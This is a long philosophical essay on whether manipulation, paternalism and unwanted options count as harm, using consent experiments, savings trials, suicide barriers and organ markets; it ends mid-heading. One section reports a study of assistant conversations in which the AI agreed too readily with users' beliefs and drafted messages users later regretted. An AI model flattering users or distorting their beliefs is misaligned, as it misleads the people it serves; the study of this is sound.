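Very little ordinary manipulation bypasses a person's reason completely. A subliminal message that got Deborah into the scanner would do so, but subliminal messages probably don't work like that. Dr P's lie works only because Deborah thinks about what he has told her. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a more modest definition in 2019, on which manipulation is influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This fits the lie but not a guilt trip. If Dr P sighed every morning about how few volunteers he had, Deborah would know he was trying to make her feel guilty.

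Another possible definition of manipulation, any influence that isn't rational, seems too broad. If Dr P puts on a clean shirt to meet Deborah, he is trying to influence her by something other than reasons, but it would be odd to call that manipulation. Massimo Renzo suggests instead that a manipulator uses a person's ability to respond to reasons against her. This describes Dr P well, because he gives Deborah a false premise and relies on her to reason sensibly from it and from her wish to help sick people.

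According to the trickery theory, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, misplaced guilt or too much attention to something unimportant. Robert Noggle defended a version of this theory in 1996. The theory fits the lie at least as well as Renzo's does, but it doesn't easily explain nagging and peer pressure, which can work on people who have made no mistake about anything.

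The pressure theory deals with those cases. Mandava and Millum describe Dr Khan, who is struggling to recruit patients for a drug trial. A colleague advises him to make them wait outside his office, then see them from behind his desk, wearing a white coat and stethoscope, because they don't like saying no to doctors. Dr P could do this to Deborah without deceiving her.

The options view accounts for pressure more easily than for trickery. If Deborah can't refuse without an awkward scene, she has lost the option of refusing and staying on easy terms with Dr P, much as Rebecca lost the option of keeping both her money and her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about a man who threatens to end a friendship unless he gets his way. So an options theorist can treat pressure as a weak form of coercion. Noggle has since tried to unify pressure and trickery by arguing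 that both work through mistakes, since people who give in to pressure act against their own better judgment. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition could cover every case.

### When manipulation makes consent invalid

Mandava and Millum avoid this dispute by stipulating that manipulation is any way of motivating people that disrespects their autonomy without coercing them. They then divide influences according to whether they change a person's options or only how the person sees them. The table shows their categories applied to Deborah.

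| What Dr P does | Form of influence | What it changes | Does it respect her autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfully explains how the study serves a cause she cares about | Persuasion | How she sees her options | Yes |
| Offers her £50 | Offer | Her options | Yes |
| Lies about the purpose of the study | Deceptive manipulation | How she sees her options | No |
| Gives her flowers first, so that she feels she owes him something | Motivational manipulation | How she sees her options | No |
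| Lures her to a party on a false pretext and asks her in front of her colleagues | Circumstantial manipulation | Her options | No |
| Threatens to have her sacked | Coercion | Her options | No |

Consent obtained disrespectfully can still be valid. Mandava and Millum hold that, for consent to be valid, the person must be capable of autonomous action, have the relevant information, understand what she is agreeing to, decide voluntarily, and indicate her agreement. The lie invalidates Deborah's consent because it leaves her without the information or the understanding. The flowers make her act on a wish to return a favour, which she would reject as a reason if she thought about it, but her consent is still valid because she knows what the study is for and can easily refuse. A threat invalidates consent when it leaves a person no reasonable alternative, so threatening to have her sacked might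 do so, but threatening to splash her shoes would not.

Mandava and Millum conclude that deception is the only form of manipulation that invalidates consent. This is awkward for the option-reduction definition, which can account for the threat and the party but seems not to cover the lie. The definition also has trouble explaining what makes the request at the party manipulative. Mandava and Millum see nothing manipulative in asking Deborah in front of her colleagues if she was going to be there anyway, yet she still loses the option of refusing in private.

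### What people think about consent and lies

Courts and philosophers mostly agree with Mandava and Millum that a lie about something important to the decision makes consent invalid. In the United States, researchers who plan to deceive their volunteers must apply for a waiver of the normal consent rules.

Sommers found that most people disagree. She asked American adults to read short stories in which one person lies to get another to agree, knowing the other would refuse if told the truth. The participants rated whether the deceived person had consented, from 0 for "not at all" to 100 for "very much".

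| Who agrees | The lie | Respondents | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deborah, to a brain scan | The research is about Alzheimer's disease | 51 | 73 |
| A patient, to ankle surgery | His insurance will pay for it | 97 | 67 |
| A man, to a police search | The police are looking for drugs, when they are really looking for guns | 58 | 82 |
| A couple, to buying a house | It has no termites | 48 | 73 |
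| A woman, to sex | Her partner is unmarried | 100 | 77 |

Sommers repeated all five stories with a nationally representative sample of 252 people, and most of them again thought the deceived person had consented. Respondents still disapproved of the liars. In the original test of the story about the married man, participants rated his behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness and rated him 13 out of 100 for likeability.

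People reacted very differently to threats. In another experiment, 111 people read about Ann, who sleeps with Kevin. In one version he lies about being married, and in the other he threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret of hers. Ratings of Ann's consent averaged 76 after the lie and 31 after the threat, although a separate group had rated the two acts about equally wrong. One respondent wrote, "Just because Ann had false information, she still had a choice". Others said the threat had left her with no choice. This is very close to Raz's contrast between manipulation and coercion, and it suggests that many people judge consent partly by which options the person had.

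Some lies did make people doubt there was consent. When a man pretended to be his identical twin to sleep with his brother's girlfriend, people's ratings of her consent averaged only 26. Sommers wondered whether this was because the lie mattered so much to the woman or because it changed what she was agreeing to. To find out, she ran an experiment with 604 people. In one story, Brett lets a professor examine him in front of medical students because he wants to help them learn. The professor lies either about whether the students will learn anything or about which part of Brett's body the exam will involve. Respondents thought the first lie mattered more to Brett but the second did more to undermine his consent.

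An options theorist can explain this result. Brett agreed to an examination of his abdomen and got an examination of his ears, so he did not get the option he chose. When the students learn nothing, he gets the examination he agreed to and is wrong only about how much good it does. But the options account is a poor guide to harm if it gives more weight to the lie that matters less to Brett. It is also hard to say which features of an act are essential to it. A follow-up paper, *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (Sommers 2023), considers two linguistic tests of how people think about actions and reports that only one of them predicts judgments of consent.

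Another of the 2020 experiments gives a less clear result. A surgeon who is already operating on a patient's ankle also corrects her bunion. Some respondents read that she had refused the extra procedure because her insurance wouldn't cover it, and others that she had agreed because the surgeon lied about the insurance. The first group rated her consent at 8 on average, and the second at 42. The second group gave some weight to her agreement despite the lie, but their average was still below the middle of the scale, and 60% of them said that as jurors they would find the surgeon had committed battery.

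In *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, Demaree-Cotton and Sommers found a similar pattern with bad decisions. People were less likely to accept someone's consent as valid if that person was unable to decide autonomously, but not if the person was able to and failed to do so. Both results suggest that people care more about what someone could have done than about how they came to do it. But the respondents were judging consent, and they could consistently say that Deborah consented and that Dr P harmed her.

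### Whether a lie can close an option

A defender of the option-reduction definition might reply that an option isn't really open to someone who has been misled about it. This is sometimes true. A safe is closed to a person who doesn't know the combination, even though she could physically dial it. If Dr P had told Deborah that the law required her to have the scan, he might have closed the option of refusing in a similar way. But in Sommers's story Deborah knows that she can refuse, and is mistaken only about what she would be giving up.

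Dr P's lie made Deborah believe she had an option that didn't exist, but it didn't change her real options. The defender could point out that she thought she was helping to cure Alzheimer's disease, and that this option wasn't open, but it wasn't open before he lied either.

Some of the measures from machine learning do better. Deborah was trying to help cure a disease and, like a passenger in the rewired lift, got something else, so she loses power on Heitzig and Potham's measure. But she loses it because she is less likely to get what she is trying to get, and a desire theorist would count that as a loss of welfare.

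Oberman's definition of power, as what a person can guarantee whatever an adviser says, takes unreliable advice into account from the start. For any utility function u, this power is

W = max min V

where V is the value of the outcome according to u. The person picks the plan that makes V as large as possible, on the assumption that the adviser will say whatever makes it as small as possible. The result depends on ε, the fraction of her behaviour that follows the advice.

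Suppose that, by Deborah's own standards, staying out of Dr P's study is worth 1 and taking part is worth 0. She plans to stay out, but there is a 30% chance that she will do whatever he tells her. The worst he can do is tell her to take part, so she can guarantee herself an expected value of 0.7. If she always did what he said, she could guarantee only 0. She can say yes or no in both cases, so the definition captures a kind of vulnerability that we would miss by counting her options.

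A person can be vulnerable without being harmed, though. On this definition, a patient who follows all the advice of an honest and excellent doctor can guarantee herself very little, but trusting the doctor may have done her only good. Oberman also leaves out changes in what the person wants. If Dr P spent months flattering Deborah until she no longer cared what his research was for, she would have a new utility function, and we can't tell from the definition whether getting her to adopt it harmed her. Adaptive preferences raise the same problem, but in Deborah's case someone changed her preferences on purpose.

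Another defence is that Dr P took away the option of deciding with true beliefs. But for him, Deborah could have decided about the study knowing what it was for. This is a very good description of what he did, and it resembles Sen's distinction between fasting and starving.

But whether Deborah lost this option depends on the baseline. Before she met Dr P she knew nothing about his study, so she has lost no true belief about it since then. If he had refused to discuss the study's purpose, she still wouldn't have known it. She has clearly lost something only if we compare her situation with one in which Dr P told her the truth. The best reason for choosing that comparison is that he owed her the truth, which is Raz's moral baseline again.

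The defence also makes the definition too easy to satisfy. If deciding with true beliefs is an option, then so is having an unscratched car, and someone who scratches the car has removed that option. Whatever theory of harm we held, we could redescribe any harm as a lost option, so we could no longer use the definition to identify harms. The defence doesn't help with the flowers case either, because Deborah's beliefs may all be true when she agrees out of a feeling of obligation.

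### Wronged but not harmed

The options theorist could accept that Dr P did not harm Deborah. He wronged her by lying, and that is enough to explain why we object. Sophie Gibert offers some support for this view, arguing that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it violates some other right, such as a right not to be deceived, and not because of anything special about manipulation.

This is reasonable to say about an hour in a scanner, but many people lose much more through manipulation. In one of Mandava and Millum's examples, Bill tells Anne that his bicycle is in perfect condition, and she pays him $100 for it. On her first ride the brakes don't work and the gears fall off. It is hard to believe that he wronged her without also harming her.

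The option-reduction definition can count Bill's lie as a harm if we assess Anne's options after the sale. She then has $100 less to spend and a bicycle she can't ride, so the lie has left her with fewer options. Ana also has fewer options once she has turned down the museum job and someone else has taken it. The definition therefore partly accounts for manipulation, because it counts the options people lose as a result of their choices.

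But honest persuasion can reduce a person's options as much as manipulation does. Suppose a charity worker tells Anne the truth about a famine and she gives $100, while her sister gives $100 to a swindler who made one up. Both now have $100 less and received nothing in return. If we measure only their options, the charity worker harmed Anne as much as the swindler harmed her sister. It seems right that Anne gave her money away while the swindler took her sister's, but the sister also handed the money over herself. The number and value of their options can't explain why her decision doesn't count in the same way, so we need a theory of manipulation or of valid consent.

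A welfare theorist can easily explain why Bill harmed Anne, but has trouble with manipulation that makes people better off. Suppose the scan reveals a small tumour in Deborah's brain and surgeons remove it in time. Without Dr P's lie, she would have died within two years. The counterfactual account therefore implies that the lie benefited her greatly overall.

That may well be correct, but we still object to the lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that almost nobody thinks manipulation is wrong only when it harms the person manipulated. So the welfare theorist also has to say that Dr P wronged Deborah without harming her overall, and can no longer criticise the options theorist for saying the same about the original story.

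Some welfare theories can still count the lie as a pro tanto harm. On a desire theory, Dr P harmed Deborah by frustrating her desire to take part only in important research, whether or not she ever finds out. The operation far outweighed that harm. Hedonists can't say this if she goes home pleased with herself because she thinks she helped to cure Alzheimer's disease. For them, the lie was good for her even before anyone found the tumour.

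### Ordinary persuasion

An autonomy theorist can say that Dr P harmed Deborah by interfering with how she made her decision. This seems the most natural description of the case, and it doesn't depend on what the scan reveals or on finding an option she lost. But the theory has to explain why persuasion, which also changes what people decide, is harmless.

In Mandava and Millum's example, Elizabeth wants Miguel to come on a ten-mile run, and points out that the marathon he has entered is only a month away. She changes his mind by honestly connecting the run with something he already cares about. If Dr P really had been studying Alzheimer's disease, he could have persuaded Deborah the same way.

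Most persuasion is less pure than this. Patients seem more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon says that 90% of people survive it than if she says that 10% die. She has to use one wording or the other, or at least put one figure first, so some people conclude that she can't be manipulating her patients by choosing the wording that favours the operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies with the example of a man on a crowded underground train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. The example shows that influence isn't innocent just because some influence is unavoidable, but it doesn't settle what the surgeon should say.

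The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation has little to do with autonomy. She says a manipulator usually relies on people to make their own choices, and so does not take those choices away. She adds that autonomous people wouldn't want a life free of manipulation, since courtship involves a good deal of it. Her first point is much like what Sommers's respondents said about Ann. But Deborah wanted to spend her time on important research, and the lie made her worse at pursuing that aim. That can reasonably be counted as a loss of autonomy, even though she still made a choice.

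Some manipulation leaves people with more autonomy. A teacher might trick a student into taking a course that teaches her to think for herself and opens up new careers. Or suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and her friend Irving makes her feel guilty to stop her. An autonomy theorist can say that Irving harmed Tonya pro tanto by interfering with one decision, but did not harm her overall because he helped her carry out a more important one. This fits the common judgment that he acted well but should have tried something more honest first.

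The theory still needs an account of which influences are legitimate. Mandava and Millum say that deceiving someone is an "illegitimate" way to interfere with their decision, and showing them relevant facts is not. Few people will disagree about those two cases, but in harder ones, such as the surgeon's choice of words, we would have to decide whether an influence was legitimate before we could say whether it had damaged anyone's autonomy. A definition of harm that depended on that judgment would have the same weakness as Raz's.

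### Distorted beliefs and borrowed words

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to measure this kind of damage in conversations between people and Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that

- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- their value judgments are not true to their own values;
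- their actions don't fit their values.

A conversation disempowers a person if it moves them in any of these directions. In one example, a man wants to protect a forest but has no time to write to the authorities, so he asks an AI system to do it for him. If the letter fails to express his view, the conversation has disempowered him, even though he could have written a better letter himself.

Sharma and colleagues say their definition of disempowerment is about "outcomes, not capacities", and it and the option-reduction definition each cover cases that the other doesn't. A prisoner with very few options can be fully empowered in Sharma's sense if he understands his situation and acts on his own values. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has a satellite receiver has lost a skill but isn't disempowered in this sense. By contrast, empowerment as machine-learning researchers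 define it needn't fall when someone comes to believe a lie.

The researchers studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, and another rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. When the researchers compared its ratings with those of human readers, more than 95% were within one step. A person's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as an assistant confirming a user's delusions or making someone's decisions for them. They also looked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as a user expressing regret.

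| What the conversation affected | Severe potential for distortion | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | None found |
| Actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | 0.018% |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The most common risk to beliefs was that the assistant agreed too readily with what the user already thought. With actions, the most common pattern was that the assistant wrote a complete message or plan and the user seemed to use it word for word. Some people sent messages that Claude had drafted to partners or relatives and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me".

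Those users were free to write something else, and most people in such conversations had asked to be told what to say, so it is unclear whether anyone manipulated them. Some philosophers think that manipulation requires an intention to influence, which an AI system may not have. Michael Klenk thinks that influencing people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons is enough, and on his view a system that flatters its users might count as manipulative. The option-reduction definition avoids this question, but under it there is no harm until the message has ended a relationship or closed some other option.

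The figures are rough and cover a single assistant. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether people later acted on what they read. They think the figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice often don't come back to say so. The classifier also makes mistakes, and at rates this low, a few false alarms in every 10,000 conversations would change the figures considerably.

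Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher than average share of thumbs up. The share was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice and showed signs of regret. But it was above average when users had come to believe something false, so anyone who measured welfare by user satisfaction would conclude that these conversations had benefited the users.

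## Constraints that help and choices that hurt

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses protects himself from a kind of manipulation by giving up an option. The Sirens' song makes sailors steer towards them and die, but Ulysses wants to hear it, so he blocks his crew's ears with wax and orders them to tie him to the mast and keep him there however much he begs. He hears the song and survives. Read literally, the option-reduction definition implies that the crew harmed him, because he could do almost nothing until the ship had passed.

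Four cases challenge the idea that people are better off with more options:

- Ulysses asks other people to constrain him.
- A stranger pulls a pedestrian out of the path of a car without asking her.
- A union leader gets a better deal because her members won't let her accept a pay cut.
- A man wishes a dinner invitation had never arrived, whether or not he accepts it.

Losing an option helps Ulysses, the pedestrian and the union leader, while gaining one hurts the man with the invitation.

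### Tied to the mast

Without ropes, Ulysses could either hear the Sirens' song and die or block his ears and live. When he ordered his crew to tie him up, their willingness to do so gave him a valuable third option, to hear the song and live. The ropes reduced his options only later, when he begged to go free. Whether the crew reduced his options therefore depends on when we assess them.

Some people make similar arrangements with a bank. In a trial published in 2006, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin surveyed 1,777 current and former customers of a bank in the Philippines, then offered 710 of them, chosen at random, a new savings account. Customers set a date or a target sum and couldn't withdraw their money until they reached it. The account paid no extra interest, so the restriction was all it added to an ordinary account. Even so, 202 customers, or 28%, opened one. Women whose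 survey answers suggested that they were especially impatient about the present were more likely to open one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among the customers who received the offer than in the control group, although most of them had turned it down.

Because the offers were assigned at random, they probably caused the difference. The trial also shows that a substantial minority of people want fewer options and will tie up their own money to get them. It doesn't show that the savers' lives went better, since some may have gone without things they needed.

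An options theorist can say that the bank harmed nobody. It gave its customers an additional option, and they gave up other options by taking it. This is a good answer as long as people don't change their minds. Some people with bipolar disorder sign what philosophers call Ulysses contracts, in which they ask doctors to treat them in a future episode even if they refuse at the time. Suppose Priya signs one in June, then falls ill in October and tells her doctors to leave her alone. If they treat her, Shiffrin's theory seems to imply that they harm the Priya of October, because her condition clashes with her will. If they don't, they leave her in a condition that the Priya of June wanted them to prevent. We can't use the theory to settle the matter until we know which of the two wishes is really hers.

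This question doesn't arise under the option-reduction definition, because the definition doesn't depend on what Priya wants. But it implies that her doctors harm her by treating her in October unless the treatment preserves more options than it removes.

### Fewer options now, more later

Defenders of the options view usually argue that a good constraint removes a few options now to keep more later. Suppose Rosa, a market trader, opens one of the restricted accounts and pays in 500 pesos a month for a year. She could buy any one of ten small things that tempt her with 500 pesos, or any one of 200 things, including a sewing machine, with a year's savings. Without the restriction, she would spend the money every month.

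| | Months 1–12 | Month 13 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | 12 × 10 = 120 options | 10 options | 130 |
| Restricted account | 0 options | 200 options | 200 |

Rosa comes out 70 options ahead, so by this definition the bank did not harm her. If we stopped counting after a year, she would be 120 behind, so the result depends on the time horizon, as it does with empowerment.

A more serious problem is that the table assumes Rosa would have spent the money, although an ordinary account also lets her save it. Each month she could buy one of the ten things or leave the money alone. These 11 choices give her 11¹², or more than three trillion, ways of using the money over the year. The restricted account leaves her only one of these, which is to save the money every month. If we count everything Rosa could do over the whole period, the restriction removes options and adds none.

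The defence therefore works only if we count the options Rosa would have in month 13, given how she is likely to behave until then. This is sensible, but it relies on predicting what she would do, whereas an option is something she could do if she chose to. Rosa finds it difficult to save without help, but she can do it, unlike Ulysses, who can't steer away from the Sirens once he hears them. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power handles her case better than simple counting, because it uses a model of how people behave. If the restriction makes Rosa much more likely to get her sewing machine when she sets out to, it can increase her power on their measure.

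In other cases, a constraint keeps no options open for later. Nell's play opened last night, and she knows the reviews are cruel and that she won't be able to resist reading them. At her request, her husband burns the newspapers. Reading them would have made her miserable all evening, but she would still have cooked dinner, helped her son with his homework and gone to bed on time, and she would have felt fine by morning. Suppose there are 20 things she could do this evening with the newspapers in the house and 19 without them. Her options on every later day are the same in both cases, so burning the newspapers lowers her total by one.

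Under the option-reduction definition, Nell's husband harmed her. Almost everybody else would say he did her a favour, because he spared her a wretched evening. A defender of the definition could say that he gave her the option of a peaceful evening, but she already had that option, since she could have left the newspapers alone. She did ask him to do it, and consent often makes it permissible to hurt someone, as when a dentist pulls a tooth, but the definition makes no exception for consent.

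We could also say that reading cruel reviews is a worthless option, so she lost nothing. Then he didn't harm her, but this doesn't explain why she should thank him. And if one of the critics had made a useful suggestion about the second act, the option would have had some value, and the definition would again count its loss as a harm.

### Stopping people for their own good

A stranger might pull a pedestrian out of the road without being asked. Gerald Dworkin's "Paternalism" (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because the person interfering believes it will be good for them. In Mill's example, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and nobody there can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. Soft paternalists would hold him back to find out whether he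 knows about the damage, and let him go on if he does. Hard paternalists think it is sometimes permissible to stop him even if he knows.

We can defend a stranger who stops a man from falling into a river by saying either that this doesn't harm the man or that the harm is justified. The difference matters because someone who harms another person needs a good enough reason, should do no more damage than necessary, and may owe an apology or compensation. If the stranger bruises the man's arm, the bruise is a harm that the rescue justifies. But it would be odd to say that losing the option of falling into the river also harmed him, even justifiably.

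The table compares him with two motorcyclists whom the law forces to wear helmets. Both know the risks and would rather not wear one.

| How we identify harm | Man held back from the bridge | Rider whose helmet saves her life | Rider who never crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, on the counterfactual account | No overall harm | No overall harm | Slight harm |
| Options at the time | Harm | Harm | Harm |
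| Options over a whole life | No harm | No harm | Slight harm |
| What others owe the person (Raz) | No harm | Depends on whether the state owes her the choice | Depends on whether the state owes her the choice |
| Clash with the person's will (Shiffrin) | No harm, since he wants to get home alive | Harm only if she minds a great deal | Harm only if she minds a great deal |

Most riders never have a serious crash, so a government that says its helmet law harms nobody is wrong about most of them, on both the welfare view and the options view. A better defense is that the law does a very small harm to many people to save a few from a very large one.

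Mill would reject this argument too, because he held that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to coerce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Raz would sometimes allow such coercion. If the state should protect autonomy, it may have a reason to stop people from destroying their own autonomy. The encyclopedia's entry on paternalism describes this as essentially Mill's argument for not letting people sell themselves into slavery, since anyone who did so would use one free choice to give up nearly all the rest.

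But adding up options over time also justifies interference that almost nobody would accept. Suppose a mountaineer has a 1% chance of dying on her next expedition, which will take two weeks. If she would otherwise live for another 40 years with about the same number of options each year, the climb reduces her expected options by 1% of 40 years' worth, or nearly five months' worth. If her brother locked her in a bedroom for those two weeks to stop her going, she would lose only two weeks' worth, so by this count he would not have harmed her.

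A welfare theorist can say that climbing may matter more to the climber than a small risk of death. Wall can say something similar, because the expedition may be a vital option, which she needs to continue the life she has chosen. Both views require us to know what climbing means to her.

Paternalism also raises a problem for the welfare view. If the brother's plan saves her life, the counterfactual account seems to imply that he did her no overall harm, yet most people would still object. One explanation is that he wronged her. According to the entry on paternalism, Kantians think that overriding an adult's decision treats her as a means to her own good. The entry also considers the possibility that being respected as an independent person is itself part of someone's good. The brother's interference would then be a pro tanto harm, but a fortnight's disrespect seems unlikely to outweigh 40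 years of life.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

The argument for keeping later options open is most persuasive when people want to do something irreversible but the wish is likely to pass. San Francisco has tested this argument by putting a steel net under the Golden Gate Bridge to prevent suicides.

Branch's *Suicides were frequent at the Golden Gate Bridge. Not anymore* describes a 1978 study by Richard Seiden, who traced 515 people whom others had persuaded not to jump between 1937 and 1971. He found that 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes, while about 30 people had died in other ways. Seiden concluded that suicidal behaviour is usually a response to a crisis. But the people he followed had let someone talk them out of jumping, so they may have been less determined than those who died.

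Before the net, about 30 people a year died by suicide at the bridge. Eight died in 2024, while workers were finishing the net, and four in 2025, none of them in the last seven months. BMJ Group's *Findings highlight the importance of barriers to prevent suicides by jumping* summarises a study that found a 73% fall in suicides in the 12 months after the net was complete, compared with the period before installation began. Staff and others intervened to stop 94 people in 2025, about half the usual number, so fewer people seem to be going there intending to die.

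These figures count only deaths at the bridge, and critics have long suspected that people would go elsewhere. Seiden's results are evidence against that, at least for people who were open to persuasion. Some people are very likely alive because of the net, though we can't say how many.

For these people, summing options over time gives the right answer, because the net closed one option and preserved all the others. They didn't ask for the net, but the entry on paternalism suggests a justification that doesn't depend on the sum. We all know that we could become depressed, so we might agree in advance to a short delay in which other people could find out what was wrong and try to help. This would make the net more like Ulysses's ropes, though nobody has actually agreed to it in advance.

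The net also removes an option from the millions of people who cross the bridge with no thought of jumping. If we simply counted each person's options, the net would harm every one of them. In September 2026 two US senators introduced a bill to pay for similar barriers elsewhere (Maxwell, 2026, *Golden Gate Bridge Suicide Net Inspires New Federal Barrier Bill*), and any opponents are unlikely to object that the barriers would harm everyone.

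### The union leader

Velleman (1992), in *Against the Right to Die*, recounts Thomas Schelling's example of a union leader who bargains better when her members won't approve a pay cut. Suppose an employer would prefer to pay £18 an hour but would pay £20 to avoid a strike, and the leader would accept £18 rather than call a strike. If her members let her agree to a cut, the employer can hold out for £18, and she has to choose between £18 and a strike. If they forbid it, the employer has to offer £20, so she can choose between £20 and a strike.

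This case is less of a problem for the options view than it first appears, because we only have to compare the leader's options after the employer has responded. She has lost an option, but she has gained a better one because the employer changed his offer.

In Gerald Dworkin's example, a night cashier in a shop may likewise be safer without the key to the safe, because robbers have a reason to point a gun at him if he can open it. But Rippon (2014), in *Imposing options on people in poverty*, adds that the cashier should put up a prominent sign saying he can't open it. A robber who hasn't seen the sign may threaten him anyway, and then the cashier would badly want the key. A constraint like this helps people only when others know about it and behave sensibly.

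### An option that hurts even if you refuse it

Dworkin argued in 1982 that an extra option can hurt even someone who chooses well and could ignore it, in an essay he later reprinted as *Is more choice better than less?* (1988). He pointed out that making decisions takes effort, and that other people may hold us responsible for how we decide. Nobody could blame us for the result before we had a choice, but once we have one, he wrote, "my failure to choose now counts against me".

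Velleman gives the example of a dinner invitation. Before an acquaintance invites you, you miss his dinner simply because nobody has asked you. Afterwards you can go, or you can refuse and risk giving offence, but you can no longer stay away without refusing. You may sensibly accept and still wish he hadn't asked. Asking first whether you wanted an invitation wouldn't have helped, because that question is just as awkward.

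Velleman argues that a legal right to die could harm patients in the same way. He assumes that patients never make mistakes, so nobody would choose to die unless it was better for them. Even so, he thinks having the option could hurt people who decline it and some who accept it.

Suppose Gwen is seriously ill and depends on her son, who spends most of his evenings and savings on her care. She thinks her life is worth living, and so far nobody expects her to explain why she is still alive. If a doctor offers her euthanasia and she declines, she is alive because she chose to be, and people can ask her to justify the choice. Even if her son says nothing, she can guess how tired he is, and she may worry that he will think her unreasonable for choosing to live. If his company is most of what makes her life good, losing his respect could make it no longer worth living. She might then rationally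 choose to die, although she would have been better off if the doctor had never made the offer.

Velleman compares this with duelling. In a society obsessed with honour, a man may have good reason to accept a challenge, because refusing would disgrace him. If the authorities can make duelling impossible, nobody loses honour by not fighting, and most of the reasons for duelling disappear.

Some patients would welcome the offer, and Velleman believes that doctors should help some of them to die. He worries that no law could pick out in advance the patients whom the offer would hurt. He concludes that the law should at most permit doctors to offer euthanasia and should never require them to. But if Frida, whose pain no drug can control, has a doctor who refuses to discuss euthanasia, she loses an option she badly wanted. Velleman shows that both groups of patients could exist, but not how large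 either is.

He accepts that patients who can refuse life-saving treatment have a very similar choice, and that having it may harm some of them just as much. He would still protect their right to refuse, because treating people against their will is assault, and he thinks this justifies the harm.

### Selling a kidney

Rippon makes a similar argument about paying people for their organs. Defenders of organ markets say that if selling a kidney is a poor person's best option, a ban makes that person worse off. Suppose Samir is in debt, and we rate how well his life would go in three situations.

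| Samir's situation | Rating |
|---|---|
| Nobody can legally sell a kidney | 5 |
| There is a market, and he sells | 4 |
| There is a market, and he refuses to sell | 2 |

Once there is a market, selling is Samir's best choice. But a ban would put him at 5, not 2, because nobody could then expect him to pay his debts with a kidney. Rippon and Velleman both deny that their arguments are paternalistic, since neither assumes that people would choose badly. They want to stop lawmakers from harming people by giving them the choice.

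Samir has one more option than before, but the value of his best option has fallen from 5 to 4. If he keeps his kidney, he might now lose his family's sympathy, his benefits or his protection from creditors, none of which was at risk before. The words "less valuable" in the option-reduction definition can therefore cover this kind of harm, provided we notice that a new option can make the old ones worse.

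Rippon cites a survey of about 300 people in Chennai, India, who had sold a kidney six years earlier on average. They had received about $1,000 each, and 96% had sold to pay off debts. Three-quarters were still in debt, average family income had fallen by a third, and 79% would not recommend selling. This is strong evidence that selling went badly for many of them, but little evidence about people who had the option and didn't use it. The anthropologist Lawrence Cohen's fieldwork in the same city is more relevant to them. He suggested that moneylenders might call in debts more aggressively in neighbourhoods where many people had sold kidneys. If so, the option was making life harder for people there before they had decided whether to sell.

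### Whether the pressure does the harm

A natural reply is that pressure from other people harms Gwen and Samir, not the options themselves. Thaysen and Sønderholm (2024) defend a version of this in *Organ Markets, Options, and an Over-Inclusiveness Objection*, arguing that Rippon's reasoning would also count against ordinary jobs. If the United States let Miguel, an unemployed man from Acapulco, work on a farm in California, his relatives and the benefits office might expect him to go. Crop workers there had about a 1 in 4,800 chance of dying at work in 2020, so two years of the job is more dangerous than donating a kidney, which kills about 1 donor in 3,000. Yet nobody thinks that Miguel is better off being kept out.

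Rippon answers that control over our own bodies is especially important to us. Thaysen and Sønderholm reply that Miguel would have to move his body 4,000 kilometres. Most people would probably find surgery a greater intrusion than a long journey, so the comparison is more convincing about risk than about control over the body. Thaysen and Sønderholm think the real problem is means-testing, which makes people use up whatever they could sell before they can get help.

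We can test the reply by removing the option and the pressure one at a time. Dworkin observes that women in the United States can legally sell their eggs, but that it isn't clear anyone puts much pressure on them to do so. Without pressure, the option seems to do little harm. If we remove the option and leave attitudes unchanged, Gwen's son is still exhausted and Samir's lender still wants his money, but nobody can expect her to accept euthanasia or him to sell a kidney. So the harm requires both the option and the pressure. Someone who leaves a gas tap open can't put all the blame on whoever lights a match, and neither can a government that creates the option knowing that pressure will follow blame only the people who apply it.

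The test also suggests leaving the option in place and reducing the pressure. A government could tell benefits offices and bankruptcy courts not to count a kidney as an asset that a person could sell. *An Even Fairer Exchange* discusses a proposal for England in which there would be only one buyer and trained assessors would interview every donor. An assessor might well discover that a husband had threatened his wife. Someone like Gwen would be much harder to protect, because nobody has threatened her or even asked her for anything.

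Defenders of organ sales can add that much of the pressure on poor people has nothing to do with kidneys. If Samir needs to pay his rent and nobody cares how he does it, a ban leaves him under the same pressure with one fewer way to relieve it. The ratings in the table would then be wrong, and a ban would harm him on both the welfare view and the options view.

Gwen used to be able to live on and keep her son's respect, and now she may have to give up one of them. Described this way, her case resembles the robber's demand for your money or your life, except that her son might be horrified to learn that she felt this way. An options theorist would do better to use this description than to say she lost the option of staying alive without having chosen to. An option is something a person could do if they chose to, and nobody can choose to have something unchosen.

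### Too much to choose from

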